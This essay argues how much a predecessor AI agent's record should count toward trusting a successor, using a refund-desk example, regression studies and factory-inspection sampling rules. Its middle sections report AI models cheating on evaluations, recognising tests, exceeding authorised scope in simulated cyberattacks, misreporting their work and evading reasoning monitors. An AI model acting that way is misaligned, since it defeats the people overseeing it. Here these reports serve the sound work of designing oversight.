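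The "no worse" argument would be most useful for AI agents in updates of this kind. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extended conservative inference to self-driving cars that change, so that safe operation before an improvement can support claims about the car after it. By contrast, the winter and summer study keeps the car's software fixed, and the study of language models assesses one model at a time, without comparing it to a predecessor. A shop that wanted to use the argument for B would still need its own evidence for *c*, which it could get most directly by replaying A's old refunds, as described earlier.

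## Why a better successor can still need closer checking

Suppose the shop replays A's 2,000 old refunds and finds that B gets five of them wrong, half as many as A. B is then better at refunds, but more wrong payments may still reach customers than before, because the staff have learned where A makes its mistakes and B may make them elsewhere.

### Errors in new places

Suppose again that eight of A's ten errors involved discounted bundles. If the staff check only bundles, they miss two of A's errors. If only one of B's five errors involves a bundle, they miss four of B's, so twice as many errors reach customers even though B makes half as many as A.

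In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) study this problem in teams where a program recommends and a person decides. They imagine a doctor whose program predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Then its developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and may follow the bad advice.

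The *compatibility score* is the share of the old agent's correct answers that the new agent also gets right. Suppose the old agent, A, is right on 90 cases out of 100 and people check the other ten, so no errors get through. The new agent, B, is right on 95. It gets nine of the ten cases A got wrong right, but it is wrong on four that A got right. The compatibility score is high, at 86/90 or about 0.96, but people who keep checking only the same ten cases will catch one of B's errors and miss the other four.

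B does more damage than A here only because people aim their checks at A's weaknesses. If they checked ten cases at random, they would miss about nine of A's ten errors and four or five of B's. So the staff who knew A's weaknesses best stand to lose the most from switching to B.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with paid online workers in a game where a program called Marvin labelled boxes as defective or not. A player who accepted a label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead pay for a perfect answer and break even. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average, and players made money only by learning which boxes it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 boxes, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did worse than they would have with the old version if the update introduced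 new errors, and better if it didn't.

With the same payoffs, people in the 100-case example would earn $3.60 with A, $2.80 with B while they kept their old habits, and $3.80 with B once they had learned its weaknesses. They would therefore need 400 later cases to make up the loss from every 100 handled with the old habits. Learning could be slow on a refund desk. With five errors in 2,000 refunds and 40 refunds a day, staff who checked everything would see one of B's errors about every ten working days. But Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and players saw the result at once. Real errors are less regular, so the staff may never have known A's weaknesses well enough to lose much by switching to B.

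The researchers also calculated scores for programs that predict crimes, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, each trained first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The lowest score was 0.40, which seems inconsistent with their definition. If an old program is right on 70% of cases and the new one is right on only 40% of those, the new one can be right on at most 58% of all cases, making it less accurate than the old one. They also write that the score is zero when all of the new program's errors are new, but that would be true of a different measure, the share of the new program's errors that the old one also made. On that measure, B would score 0.2 in the example above instead of 0.96, so a supplier who quotes a compatibility score should explain how it was calculated.

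Developers can reduce the number of new errors by penalizing them during training. Bansal and colleagues did this and found that a small increase in compatibility with the old model reduced accuracy only slightly, while a large increase reduced it more. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), other methods include training the new model partly to imitate the old one, or combining several models.

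### How much do language model updates break?

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured how often new versions of language models get wrong what the old versions got right. The models graded passages from 0 to 3 for their relevance to a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human grades from two collections, dated 2019 and 2020. Each new version received the same instructions as the old one.

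| Update | Grades matching the human ones, 2019 collection | Same, 2020 collection | Right before, wrong after (share of all grades) | Approximate compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 56% to 36% | 60% to 39% | 28.0% | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58% to 43% | 59% to 49% | 22.6% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% to 36% | 24% to 41% | 6.7% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 47% to 54% | 59% to 62% | 5.7% | 0.9 |
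| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45% to 47% | 52% to 51% | 2.3% | 0.95 |

The last column is a conversion from Yu and colleagues' other figures. They describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades. The older model matched the human graders at most 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini matched them about 20 percentage points less often. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong at least a third of the grades the older model got right, which is more than 28.0%. The conversion puts that share at nearly half.

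Llama 3.1 is the most instructive case for the shop because it was much more accurate than Llama 3 but still misgraded about three in ten of the items Llama 3 had graded correctly. Some of that loss is probably harmless, because Llama 3 matched the human grade about as often as random guessing among four grades would. Some of its correct grades were therefore luck, which no successor could be expected to repeat.

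Which model was more accurate depended on the instructions. GPT-5 Mini was much less accurate than GPT-4o Mini with the first set, but slightly more accurate with a second set, which made the model answer a list of questions about each passage before grading it. A shop that gives B the instructions it wrote for A may therefore be testing how well those instructions suit B.

Yu and colleagues also had a Gemini model diagnose the new errors of later Gemini versions. Under the second set of instructions, it found that in 18.3% of these errors the model had reasoned soundly but given a grade that contradicted its reasoning. A model's diagnosis of its own family is weak evidence, although the researchers checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with it. If B makes errors of this kind, a clerk who reads only its explanation and not the sum will miss them.

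In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six updates of small open models. Every update raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 29 percentage points, but a new model could still fail where the old one had succeeded. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. Their counts imply that in each of the five updates they mainly analysed, the new model failed at least 8% of the problems that the old model had solved in one programming benchmark.

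If the new errors fell on cases that A had found difficult, the staff could concentrate on those. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model had been less confident about the answers that the new one got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the old model had been less confident about a lost answer than a retained one in 74% to 84% of comparisons. On programming problems the figure was between 44% and 70%, where 50% is chance. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This gave a clear gain in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old model also fails on cases that the new one gets right.

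Both studies may count some noise as regression. An agent that gets a borderline refund right nine times in ten will sometimes change its answer without any update. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times and found that overall accuracy barely changed, but that doesn't show how many individual grades changed. The shop can measure the noise by running A twice on the same old requests and counting how often its answers differ. Only differences between A's and B's answers beyond that number are evidence of a change from A to B.

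### When the record is wrong about the agent

All these comparisons assume that the correct answers are known, but reviewers miss some errors. If they catch 80% of errors, they record an average of 10 for every 12.5 the agent makes.

If reviewers caught the same share of each agent's errors, the log would undercount both in the same proportion. But suppose they catch 80% of A's errors and only 40% of B's, because B explains its wrong refunds more convincingly. If each agent makes 12.5 errors, the log will show 10 for A and 5 for B. B will seem to make half as many errors as A, when its errors are only harder to see. Reviewer complacency after a long run of correct refunds would also skew the comparison in B's favor.

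The shop can estimate its catch rate by having two people review the same refunds separately. If each finds 10 errors and 8 are the same, each reviewer found 8 of the other's 10. That gives a catch rate of 80% and a likely total of 12.5 errors. This works only if the reviewers miss different things. Errors that look right to both reviewers appear on neither list, so the true total is probably higher.

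Even perfect reviewers need a rule for what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden strategies, and METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

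| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it wasn't a neutral choice. The refund desk makes a similar choice if it counts a refund as successful when nobody complains. Customers complain about refunds that are too small but usually not about ones that are too large, so an agent could improve its record by overpaying.

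An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose B recognises 60 of 100 test cases and follows its instructions in all 60, but breaks them in two of the other 40. The test record shows a violation rate of 2%. In live work, where there are no tests to recognise, the rate would be 5%.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was in. It found some misconduct, including concealment, and took a little comfort from having found it, since this suggested that worse behaviour would also be noticed. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR says, it could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. I think that is right as far as it goes, but it leaves a successor with no way to earn trust through good behaviour in tests alone. Evidence from live work, where the agent has nothing to recognise, would have to settle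 the matter. (OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

### Doing the job well and staying within authority

Suppose the shop lets B issue credits of up to $20. A customer's parcel arrives a month late, and B gives him a $60 credit. The manager would have approved that amount if asked, so the error log records a success. But B exceeded its limit without permission, and a log of right and wrong amounts can't show this. Xie and colleagues found that people judge an agent's ability and its intentions separately, and the shop's records should separate them too.

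A successor can act outside the scope of its task more often than the model it replaces. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack on simulated software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

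These are rates of completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and skill. GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it held back or that it wasn't skilled enough. Suppose A tries ten times to issue a credit above its limit and the payment system blocks nine attempts, while B tries five times and gets around the block every time. B is less inclined to overstep, but it issues five forbidden credits while A issues one. A more competent agent needs stricter limits even if its inclinations haven't changed.

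Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A supervisor who counted requests for permission would have thought Astra was the most careful of the three models.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target, which were 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. These opposite results can both be true, since an agent may respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. Six days after publishing its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures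 does not establish reliability across settings.

AISI says another limitation of its test is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could have made it more cautious than usual, or less cautious if it concluded that nobody could get hurt. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Something somewhat similar happened in July 2026, when autonomous agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

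In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and misreported what it had done in some tests, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off. The company had made the model less likely to give up before finishing a task, and an agent that persists despite obstacles may also exceed its limits.

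OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend). However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising evaluations. It was also better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. A supervisor who relied on the agent's own account of its work would get less complete information after this update, although the agent had become more capable.

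A record of staying within authority also accumulates more slowly than a record of correct sums, because most refunds give an agent no reason to exceed its powers. If A handled 2,000 refunds without doing so, but only 30 involved a customer whose request A couldn't satisfy within the rules, the evidence comes from those 30. With no violations in 30 opportunities, the shop can be 95% sure only that the violation rate is below about 10%, whereas none in 2,000 opportunities would have put that limit at 0.15%. The record is even weaker evidence about B, because A's record counts only partly towards B's.

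### What carries over from a good record

Every update Sheng and Lu studied raised average accuracy, so these results don't show that successors are usually worse. The smallest of the Gemini updates in the table kept about 95% of the earlier correct grades. A shop that checks refunds at random should welcome a successor that makes half as many errors, whichever refunds they affect.

The gains can also be very large. In AISI's hardest simulated test of attacks on a company network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median time fell from 42.6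 hours to 15.4. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were present, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. These conditions make the result a poor guide to real networks, but they don't account for such a wide gap between the models. Greater skill at attacking networks also makes it more dangerous when a model oversteps.

How far A's record applies to B depends on what changed between them. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it had already concluded that incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain severe risks, such as a model replicating itself outside human control. METR extended that conclusion to this model because it found no risk-critical changes to what the model could do in the world, how it was built or what its training rewarded. It also measured the model's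 time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. By this standard, A's record covers B's refunds better than B's credits, because permission to issue credits is a change in what the agent can do.

The parts of A's record that depend least on A carry over best to B. The 2,000 requests with verified answers are as useful for testing B as they were for judging A. The staff's knowledge of the work, such as which claims are often fraudulent and which mistakes are expensive, also remains just as useful. A's overall error rate carries over less well, and A's pattern of errors even less well, at least after a major update. A's clean record of staying within its authority may carry over least, judging by how differently successive OpenAI models behaved in AISI's simulations.

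The shop can turn each of A's known failures into a test for B, including any time A exceeded its limits. AISI similarly called information from earlier incidents a valuable tool for assessing a model's behaviour. It added that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this.

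## Setting and revising the amount of oversight

Even if B passes every test the shop builds from A's failures, the staff still have to decide which of B's live refunds to check. For a single refund, they can compare what a check saves with what it costs.

### When a check pays for itself

A check saves money only if B has made an error and the check catches it in time. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

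error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $2 of staff time and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error loses the whole refund. Checking is then worth its cost for any refund larger than $2 / (0.8 × error rate). The table uses the three error rates estimated earlier, with A's record given full weight, one-tenth weight or no weight.

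| B's own results | A's record in full | At one tenth | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $455 | $253 | $5 |
| 100 refunds, no errors | $478 | $378 | $255 |
| 100 refunds, 3 errors | $375 | $151 | $64 |

The choice of weight changes the threshold by a factor of 91 on B's first morning, but by less than a factor of two after 100 correct refunds. So managers who can't agree on how much weight to give A's record can check everything for two or three days, after which most of their disagreement won't matter.

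A single threshold ignores differences between kinds of refund, which can be large. In the earlier example, A made 8 errors in 600 claims for damaged goods and 2 in 1,400 ordinary returns. At those rates, a check is worth its cost for damage claims above $188 and ordinary returns above $1,750.

The threshold also depends on the share of errors the check catches. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects. If the staff caught only that share of errors, the threshold would rise from $378 to $774. A weak check is worth making less often, which is a good reason to improve it before checking more.

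### Reviewers have limited attention

The rule treats each check as independent of the others, but a clerk who has just made 30 checks may be too tired to do the 31st well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that this fatigue can make the outcome less safe when people are asked to review more of a coding agent's actions. In that case, the safest amount of review is less than full review.

Suppose a clerk catches 80% of the errors in the refunds she reviews when she reviews only the 10 riskiest of the day, but only 40% when she reviews all 40. If those 10 contain 60% of the day's errors, she catches 48% of all errors by reviewing 10 refunds and 40% by reviewing all of them. This advantage depends on the shop being able to tell which refunds are risky. If the errors were spread evenly, reviewing all 40 would catch twice as many as reviewing 10.

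Some agents' errors are easier to pick out than others'. *READY or Not* (2026), which includes a case study of clinical audits, describes a way to measure this. The agent completes a set of test cases on its own, and evaluators record a signal for each case, such as the agent's stated confidence. They can then try many review thresholds on the saved results without rerunning the agent. The reliability of the whole process is the share of all cases that people correctly accept without review, plus the share they review multiplied by the chance that review gets a case right.

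Suppose agents A and B each get 95 of 100 refunds right, staff review the 20 refunds with the lowest confidence, and 95% of reviewed refunds come out right. If those 20 include four of A's five errors, the process gets 98 right. If they include only one of B's five, it gets 95 right, the same as with no review. Staff would need to choose B's refunds for review using a different signal, or at random, even though B's error rate is the same as A's.

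### Why averages are not enough

The checking rule compares averages, which is reasonable when losses are small and frequent. Suppose instead that one refund in 100,000 triggers a fault that sends out $100,000. A check saves 80 cents per refund on average but costs $2, so under the rule the shop wouldn't check.

At 10,000 refunds a year, the shop saves $20,000 by not checking and gives up $8,000 in prevented losses. But it also accepts a 10% chance each year of losing $100,000, or a 39% chance over five years. A large retailer could treat such a loss as a routine cost. A small shop might go bankrupt and never collect the later savings. Its owner could still use the rule by counting bankruptcy as a loss of more than $250,000, but the result would then depend mostly on the figure chosen.

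The shop also can't learn such a low rate from A's record. If none of A's 2,000 refunds triggered the fault, the shop can be 95% sure only that the rate is below about 0.15%. At that rate, each check would save $120 on average, so the same clean record is consistent with a check being worth either 80 cents or $120.

### Stating risk tolerance as a limit and a confidence

The people in charge can express their risk tolerance more directly with two numbers, the highest error rate they will accept and how sure they want to be that B is below it. An agent with an error rate of 1% gets *n* tasks in a row right with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 error-free tasks show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, the number is 2,995. In general,

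n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − highest acceptable error rate)

rounded up. At 40 refunds a day, 299 take about a week and a half of working days, and 2,995 take 75 days. That is longer than any of the three gaps between Claude Opus versions in Epoch's table, so the shop might never finish testing one version at the stricter limit before the next was on sale.

The formula assumes that the staff notice every error. If they catch 80% of errors, they need 373 refunds without a detected error to show an error rate below 1%.

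The test is also hard to pass. An agent with A's error rate of 0.5%, well within the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting 299 refunds in a row right. The shop can instead allow one error in 473 refunds or two in 628 with the same confidence, but it should choose one of the three tests in advance. If B needed to pass only one of the three, it would have more than a 5% chance of passing even with an error rate of 1%.

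A's record can shorten the test, but only for some limits. The table shows how many error-free refunds B needs for 95% confidence if the count starts from the uniform prior used earlier. (With no record from A, the numbers are one lower than the formula gives, because this prior includes an imaginary success.)

| Highest acceptable error rate | A's record in full | At one tenth | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
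| 2% | 0 | 35 | 148 |
| 1% | 0 | 272 | 298 |
| 0.1% | about 15,000 | about 4,500 | 2,994 |

Counted at one tenth of its weight, A's record shortens the shop's test by 113 refunds at the 2% limit but only 26 at the 1% limit. At the 0.1% limit it lengthens the test, because A made about five times as many errors as that limit allows, which is evidence against B if B resembles A. The zeros in the first column mean that someone who counts A's record in full would consider B proven before B had paid any refunds.

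### Approval before irreversible actions

In the checking rule, the chance of catching an error must mean the chance of catching it in time to prevent the loss. Once a payment that nobody can recover has been made, even a careful check can't prevent the loss, and staff can only use it to learn something about B.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. It also warns that if an agent keeps working while it waits for a decision, a rejection may arrive after that work has had other effects. If B emails the customer that the money is on its way before anyone approves the payment, the approval step comes too late to prevent a dispute.

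When an irreversible error would also be severe, a good record doesn't remove the need for approval, because no realistic record is long enough. If the owner will accept at most one disastrous transfer in 100,000, B must make about 300,000 transfers without one to show at 95% confidence that it meets that limit. At 10,000 transfers a year, that takes 30 years. The ordinary checking rule covers an unrecoverable $5 refund, because the loss is only $5.

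Food inspectors face the same problem with defects that can make people ill. The sampling guidelines of Codex (2004), the international food-standards body, give the example of a batch of 3,454 sealed cans. The inspector wants at most a 0.1% chance of missing the problem if more than 0.2% of the cans have faulty seals. She would have to test 2,165 cans, nearly two thirds of the batch, and reject the batch if even one failed. Because the test may destroy the can, Codex notes the value of instead doing a simple, harmless test on every can, such as checking whether its ends are drawn inwards.

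The shop can also apply an automatic limit to every payment, so that B can't send more than the customer paid. It can make some actions reversible too, for example by holding each transfer for a day. Both measures help because the person approving payments also misses some errors, and might catch only 80% of them.

### Checking in order to learn

Checks can be worthwhile even when they cost more than they save. If B gets 2% of refunds wrong and the average refund is $50, a check costs $2 and saves 80 cents on average. But the staff don't know that B's error rate is 2%, and they can find out only by checking.

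Suppose B makes errors on 2% of refunds, and the staff catch 80% of the errors in the refunds they check. If they check a random tenth of 500 refunds, they have a 55% chance of finding at least one error. If they check half, the chance is 98%. With the smaller sample, the shop could easily conclude that B makes no errors.

One error isn't enough to show that B is bad, though. If B's error rate were 0.5%, checking half would still find at least one error 63% of the time. It would be better to act only if the 250 checks find three or more errors. That would happen 76% of the time with an agent that gets 2% wrong, and 8% of the time with one that gets 0.5% wrong.

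The 250 checks cost $500. Over the next 10,000 refunds, an agent with a 2% error rate would lose $7,500 more than one with a 0.5% rate. If there is a 10% chance that B has the 2% rate, and the shop would replace it with an agent as good as A, the checks save an average of 0.1 × 0.76 × $7,500, or $570. They also recover some money directly. The shop has to weigh these savings against the cost of an occasional false alarm.

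These figures require a random sample, not one aimed at A's old mistakes. The shop can also add a few deliberately wrong refunds to the review queue, with the payments blocked, to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### A schedule for a new agent

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, treats autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. The shop could use three levels of autonomy for B's refunds and start B at level 1. The limits are based on the assumptions that the owner wants 95% confidence that B's error rate is below 2%, and that A's record is given one tenth of its full weight.

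| Level | What the staff check | When they loosen | When they tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every refund, before payment | At most two errors in 185 refunds | They stop B if it keeps failing this test |
| 2 | Refunds above the threshold, before payment, and a random half of the rest afterwards | At most two errors in 250 random checks | Three errors in 250 random checks |
| 3 | Refunds above the threshold, before payment, and a random tenth of the rest afterwards | No further | Two errors in the last 50 random checks |

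Without A's record, B would have to make at most two errors in 313 refunds to pass the first test. Counting the record at one tenth saves about three days of full checking, a modest but useful gain from its 2,000 refunds. But if B's error rate is really 2%, the shorter test also raises its chance of passing from 5% to 28%. The 95% confidence in the shorter test depends on one tenth being the right weight.

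A clean count alone isn't enough to justify moving down a level. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them, among other conditions. The paper offers this as a heuristic, not an established law. Before the refund desk's staff switch from approving B's payments to checking them afterwards, they would need to test whether someone can stop B and reverse its payments.

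The shop should tighten oversight faster than it loosens it, because a week of unnecessary checks costs at most a few hundred dollars, while an unnoticed fault can cost far more. Some events, such as B exceeding its authority, should trigger tightening the first time they happen. The shop doesn't always have to go back a whole level. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns in an agent's audit trail and responds by lowering the sum the agent may commit without approval, or by sending newly discovered suppliers to a person. The shop could similarly lower B's payment limit, or have a person approve refunds to new customers.

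The shop should also restart the schedule after a significant change. Zhu and Cai treat the model, the software around it, its environment and the user or institution that delegates to it as one system. A new model or new instructions would therefore turn the current record into a predecessor's record, which the shop would give less weight. If only the tasks change, the reset can be narrower. For example, if B starts issuing credits, the credits begin at level 1 while refunds stay at their current level, unless the change also affects how B handles refunds.

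### A precedent from factory inspection

Manufacturers have used rules like these for decades. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the third edition of an international standard for inspecting goods in batches, or lots. It descends from the American military standard MIL-STD 105, according to *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026). An inspector takes a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the number of defective items doesn't exceed a set limit. *Switching rules* set how strict the next inspection should be.

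Codex sets out the rules of the 1989 edition. An inspector moves from *normal* to *tightened* inspection as soon as two lots fail within a run of five. She returns to normal after five lots in a row pass. She may move from normal to *reduced* inspection after 10 lots in a row pass with few enough defects in total, if production is steady and the responsible authority wants the change. Samples on reduced inspection are typically two fifths the normal size, and one failed lot sends her back to normal. If five lots fail on tightened inspection, she stops accepting the product until the producer has improved it.

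Later editions kept most of this. A chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows a running score that must reach 30 in place of the 10 lots. The 2026 edition adds a step in which an inspector skips some lots entirely once the producer and product have qualified.

To apply the 1989 rules to B, we treat three days' work, or 120 refunds, as one lot. For a strict quality level (0.65%), the sample size in Codex's table is 20, with no errors allowed. For the results below, we assume that staff catch every error in the sample, and we consider only the number of lots that pass or fail.

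| Event under normal inspection | Agent with 0.5% errors | Agent with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| One lot passes | 90% | 67% |
| At least two of five lots fail, so inspection tightens | 7% | 54% |
| Ten lots in a row pass, so inspection may relax | 37% | 2% |

A single sample of 20 hardly distinguishes these two agents, but the switching rules separate them fairly well over time. The rules use simple counts that a busy refund desk could keep on paper.

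The requirement of steady production matters most when B replaces A. Codex explains that after a break in production, good recent quality may no longer be a reason to believe present quality is good. ISO likewise intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and applies it separately to each process. Under these rules, B would start on normal inspection with no credit for A's record. This is simpler than deciding how much weight to give that record, but harsh if B is only a small update.

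The analogy with factory inspection fails in several ways. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the previous edition, is meant to make suppliers maintain quality through the "economic and psychological pressure" of having lots refused. Rejections put no such pressure on B, and the company that makes its model may never hear that a small shop has rejected three days of refunds. A factory's customer can also return a bad lot, but B's refunds have usually gone out by the time anyone samples them.

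The samples are too small to reliably catch rare or expensive errors. If an agent got 5% of refunds wrong, about a third of its lots would pass normal inspection. About two thirds would pass reduced inspection, which uses samples of eight, so a sudden decline to that error rate would take an average of three lots, or nine working days, to show up. A mistaken $5 refund also counts the same as a mistaken $500 one unless the shop puts them in separate classes.

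Finally, ISO designed the rules for long series of lots. Ten lots take B 30 working days, so a shop that installed every update might have to return to normal inspection just as it qualified for reduced inspection.

### Three versions of B

The right amount of oversight depends on which B the shop buys. The table compares a small update of A, a new model from the same supplier, and another company's agent that sends refunds by bank transfer. The weights and limits are illustrative.

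| | Small update of A | New model, same supplier | Another company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Card refunds | Card refunds, and credits up to $20 | Bank transfers up to $5,000 |
| Task similarity | Same task | Same for refunds, partial for credits | Similar decisions, new way of paying |
| Familiarity | Staff know A's errors and most still apply; A's record counts at one half | Record counts at one tenth for refunds, not at all for credits | Record doesn't count |
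| Criticality | Moderate; the shop can recover most errors | Low for credits, which it can cancel until the customer spends them | High; the shop can't recover the money |
| Risk tolerance, at 95% confidence | Below 2% | Below 2% for refunds, 5% for credits | Below 0.1% |
| Starting oversight | Level 2, with approval above $418 | Level 1 for both tasks | Approval of every transfer |
| First loosening | At most two errors in 250 random checks | At most two errors in 185 refunds; separately, at most two in 124 credits | None on the record alone |

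Task similarity and familiarity affect the result mainly by changing the weight given to A's record, which changes the estimated error rate. Familiarity with the work can also make a check more likely to catch an error. How critical the task is determines the loss from an error and whether a check afterwards can still prevent that loss.

The less risk the owner accepts, the longer the trial has to be, even if B itself and A's record stay the same. If the owner wanted B's refund error rate below 1% instead of 2%, B would have to make at most two errors in 572 refunds, which would take 14 days of full checking instead of five.

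The factors can favor different amounts of oversight, as they do for credits. Nobody has any record of how B handles credits, so they start at level 1. But even if B makes two errors in 124 credits, its estimated error rate is 2.4%, and a $2 check is worth its cost only for credits above $105, while no credit can exceed $20. After the trial, the staff should therefore sample credits only to learn whether B is getting worse.

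### Can checking scale?

Checking 40,000 refunds a day at two minutes each would take 167 people working eight hours. Mitchell and colleagues say that an agent's intermediate steps, such as its plans and its use of tools, appear faster than people can meaningfully review them. They recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to recognise fatigue, but employing 167 people would still be unaffordable.

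Part of this objection is mistaken, because the number of checks needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on volume. A random sample of 299 refunds with no errors among them supports the same conclusion whether B paid 2,000 refunds that month or two million. The work of catching individual errors does grow with volume. Above the threshold, each of those checks still pays for itself on average, but the shop may not find enough people to do them.

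It could have a second program check every refund and flag suspicious ones for staff to review. Suppose this program costs one cent per refund, flags 60% of B's errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct refunds. If B handles 40,000 refunds a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong, it makes 200 errors a day. The program flags 120 of these errors, along with 1,194 correct refunds. Five or six people can review these 1,314 cases, and if they notice 80% of the flagged errors, they catch 96.

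Automated review is somewhat less accurate than full human review, which would catch 160 errors. But under the checking rule, automated review is now worthwhile for refunds above about $32, compared with $500 for human checking alone. The reviewers' job also becomes less monotonous, since one in 11 flagged refunds is wrong, compared with one in 200 refunds under full human review.

This calculation depends on the program's error rate, which the shop has to measure. Nobody looks at the 80 errors the program misses each day, and they make up only about one in 480 of the refunds it passes, so a small random sample of those refunds would probably contain none. A's ten known errors and the deliberately wrong refunds are more useful, because the shop can see how many of them the program flags. The test should also include the kinds of mistake that B makes, because if the program uses the same language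 model as B, it may well accept B's errors for the same reasons that B made them.

The reviewing program may also get worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that automated judges of agents can drift, and recommends audits that don't require people to review every action. If the audits find a decline, the shop can recalibrate the program, add a fixed rule or return more cases to people. The paper also advises having a monitor decide whether to escalate a case, but not make the decision under review.

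A program that chooses what to check might also check less after a long run without errors, as the more capable models did in Chen's experiment. The shop can prevent this by setting the number of checks in advance. The supplier will eventually replace the reviewing program's model, and the shop will again have a new agent and only the old one's record. It will then need to test the new agent on the known errors before cutting back on human checks.

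## Rules under which a new system inherits approval

The refund shop can decide for itself how much A's record counts toward B, but the maker of an infusion pump needs a regulator to clear a new pump before anyone may sell it. Regulators have therefore written rules about when a new product may rely on an older one's approval, and companies that develop AI models have begun to write similar rules for themselves.

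### Substantial equivalence

Since 1976, American law has divided medical devices into three classes according to how much regulation they need. A device in the highest class, Class III, typically needs premarket approval, which requires its maker to show that it is safe and effective. Most other devices that need review take an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker compares the new device with one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*, and the FDA clears the new device if it finds the two "substantially equivalent". According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of reviewed devices reach the market this way.

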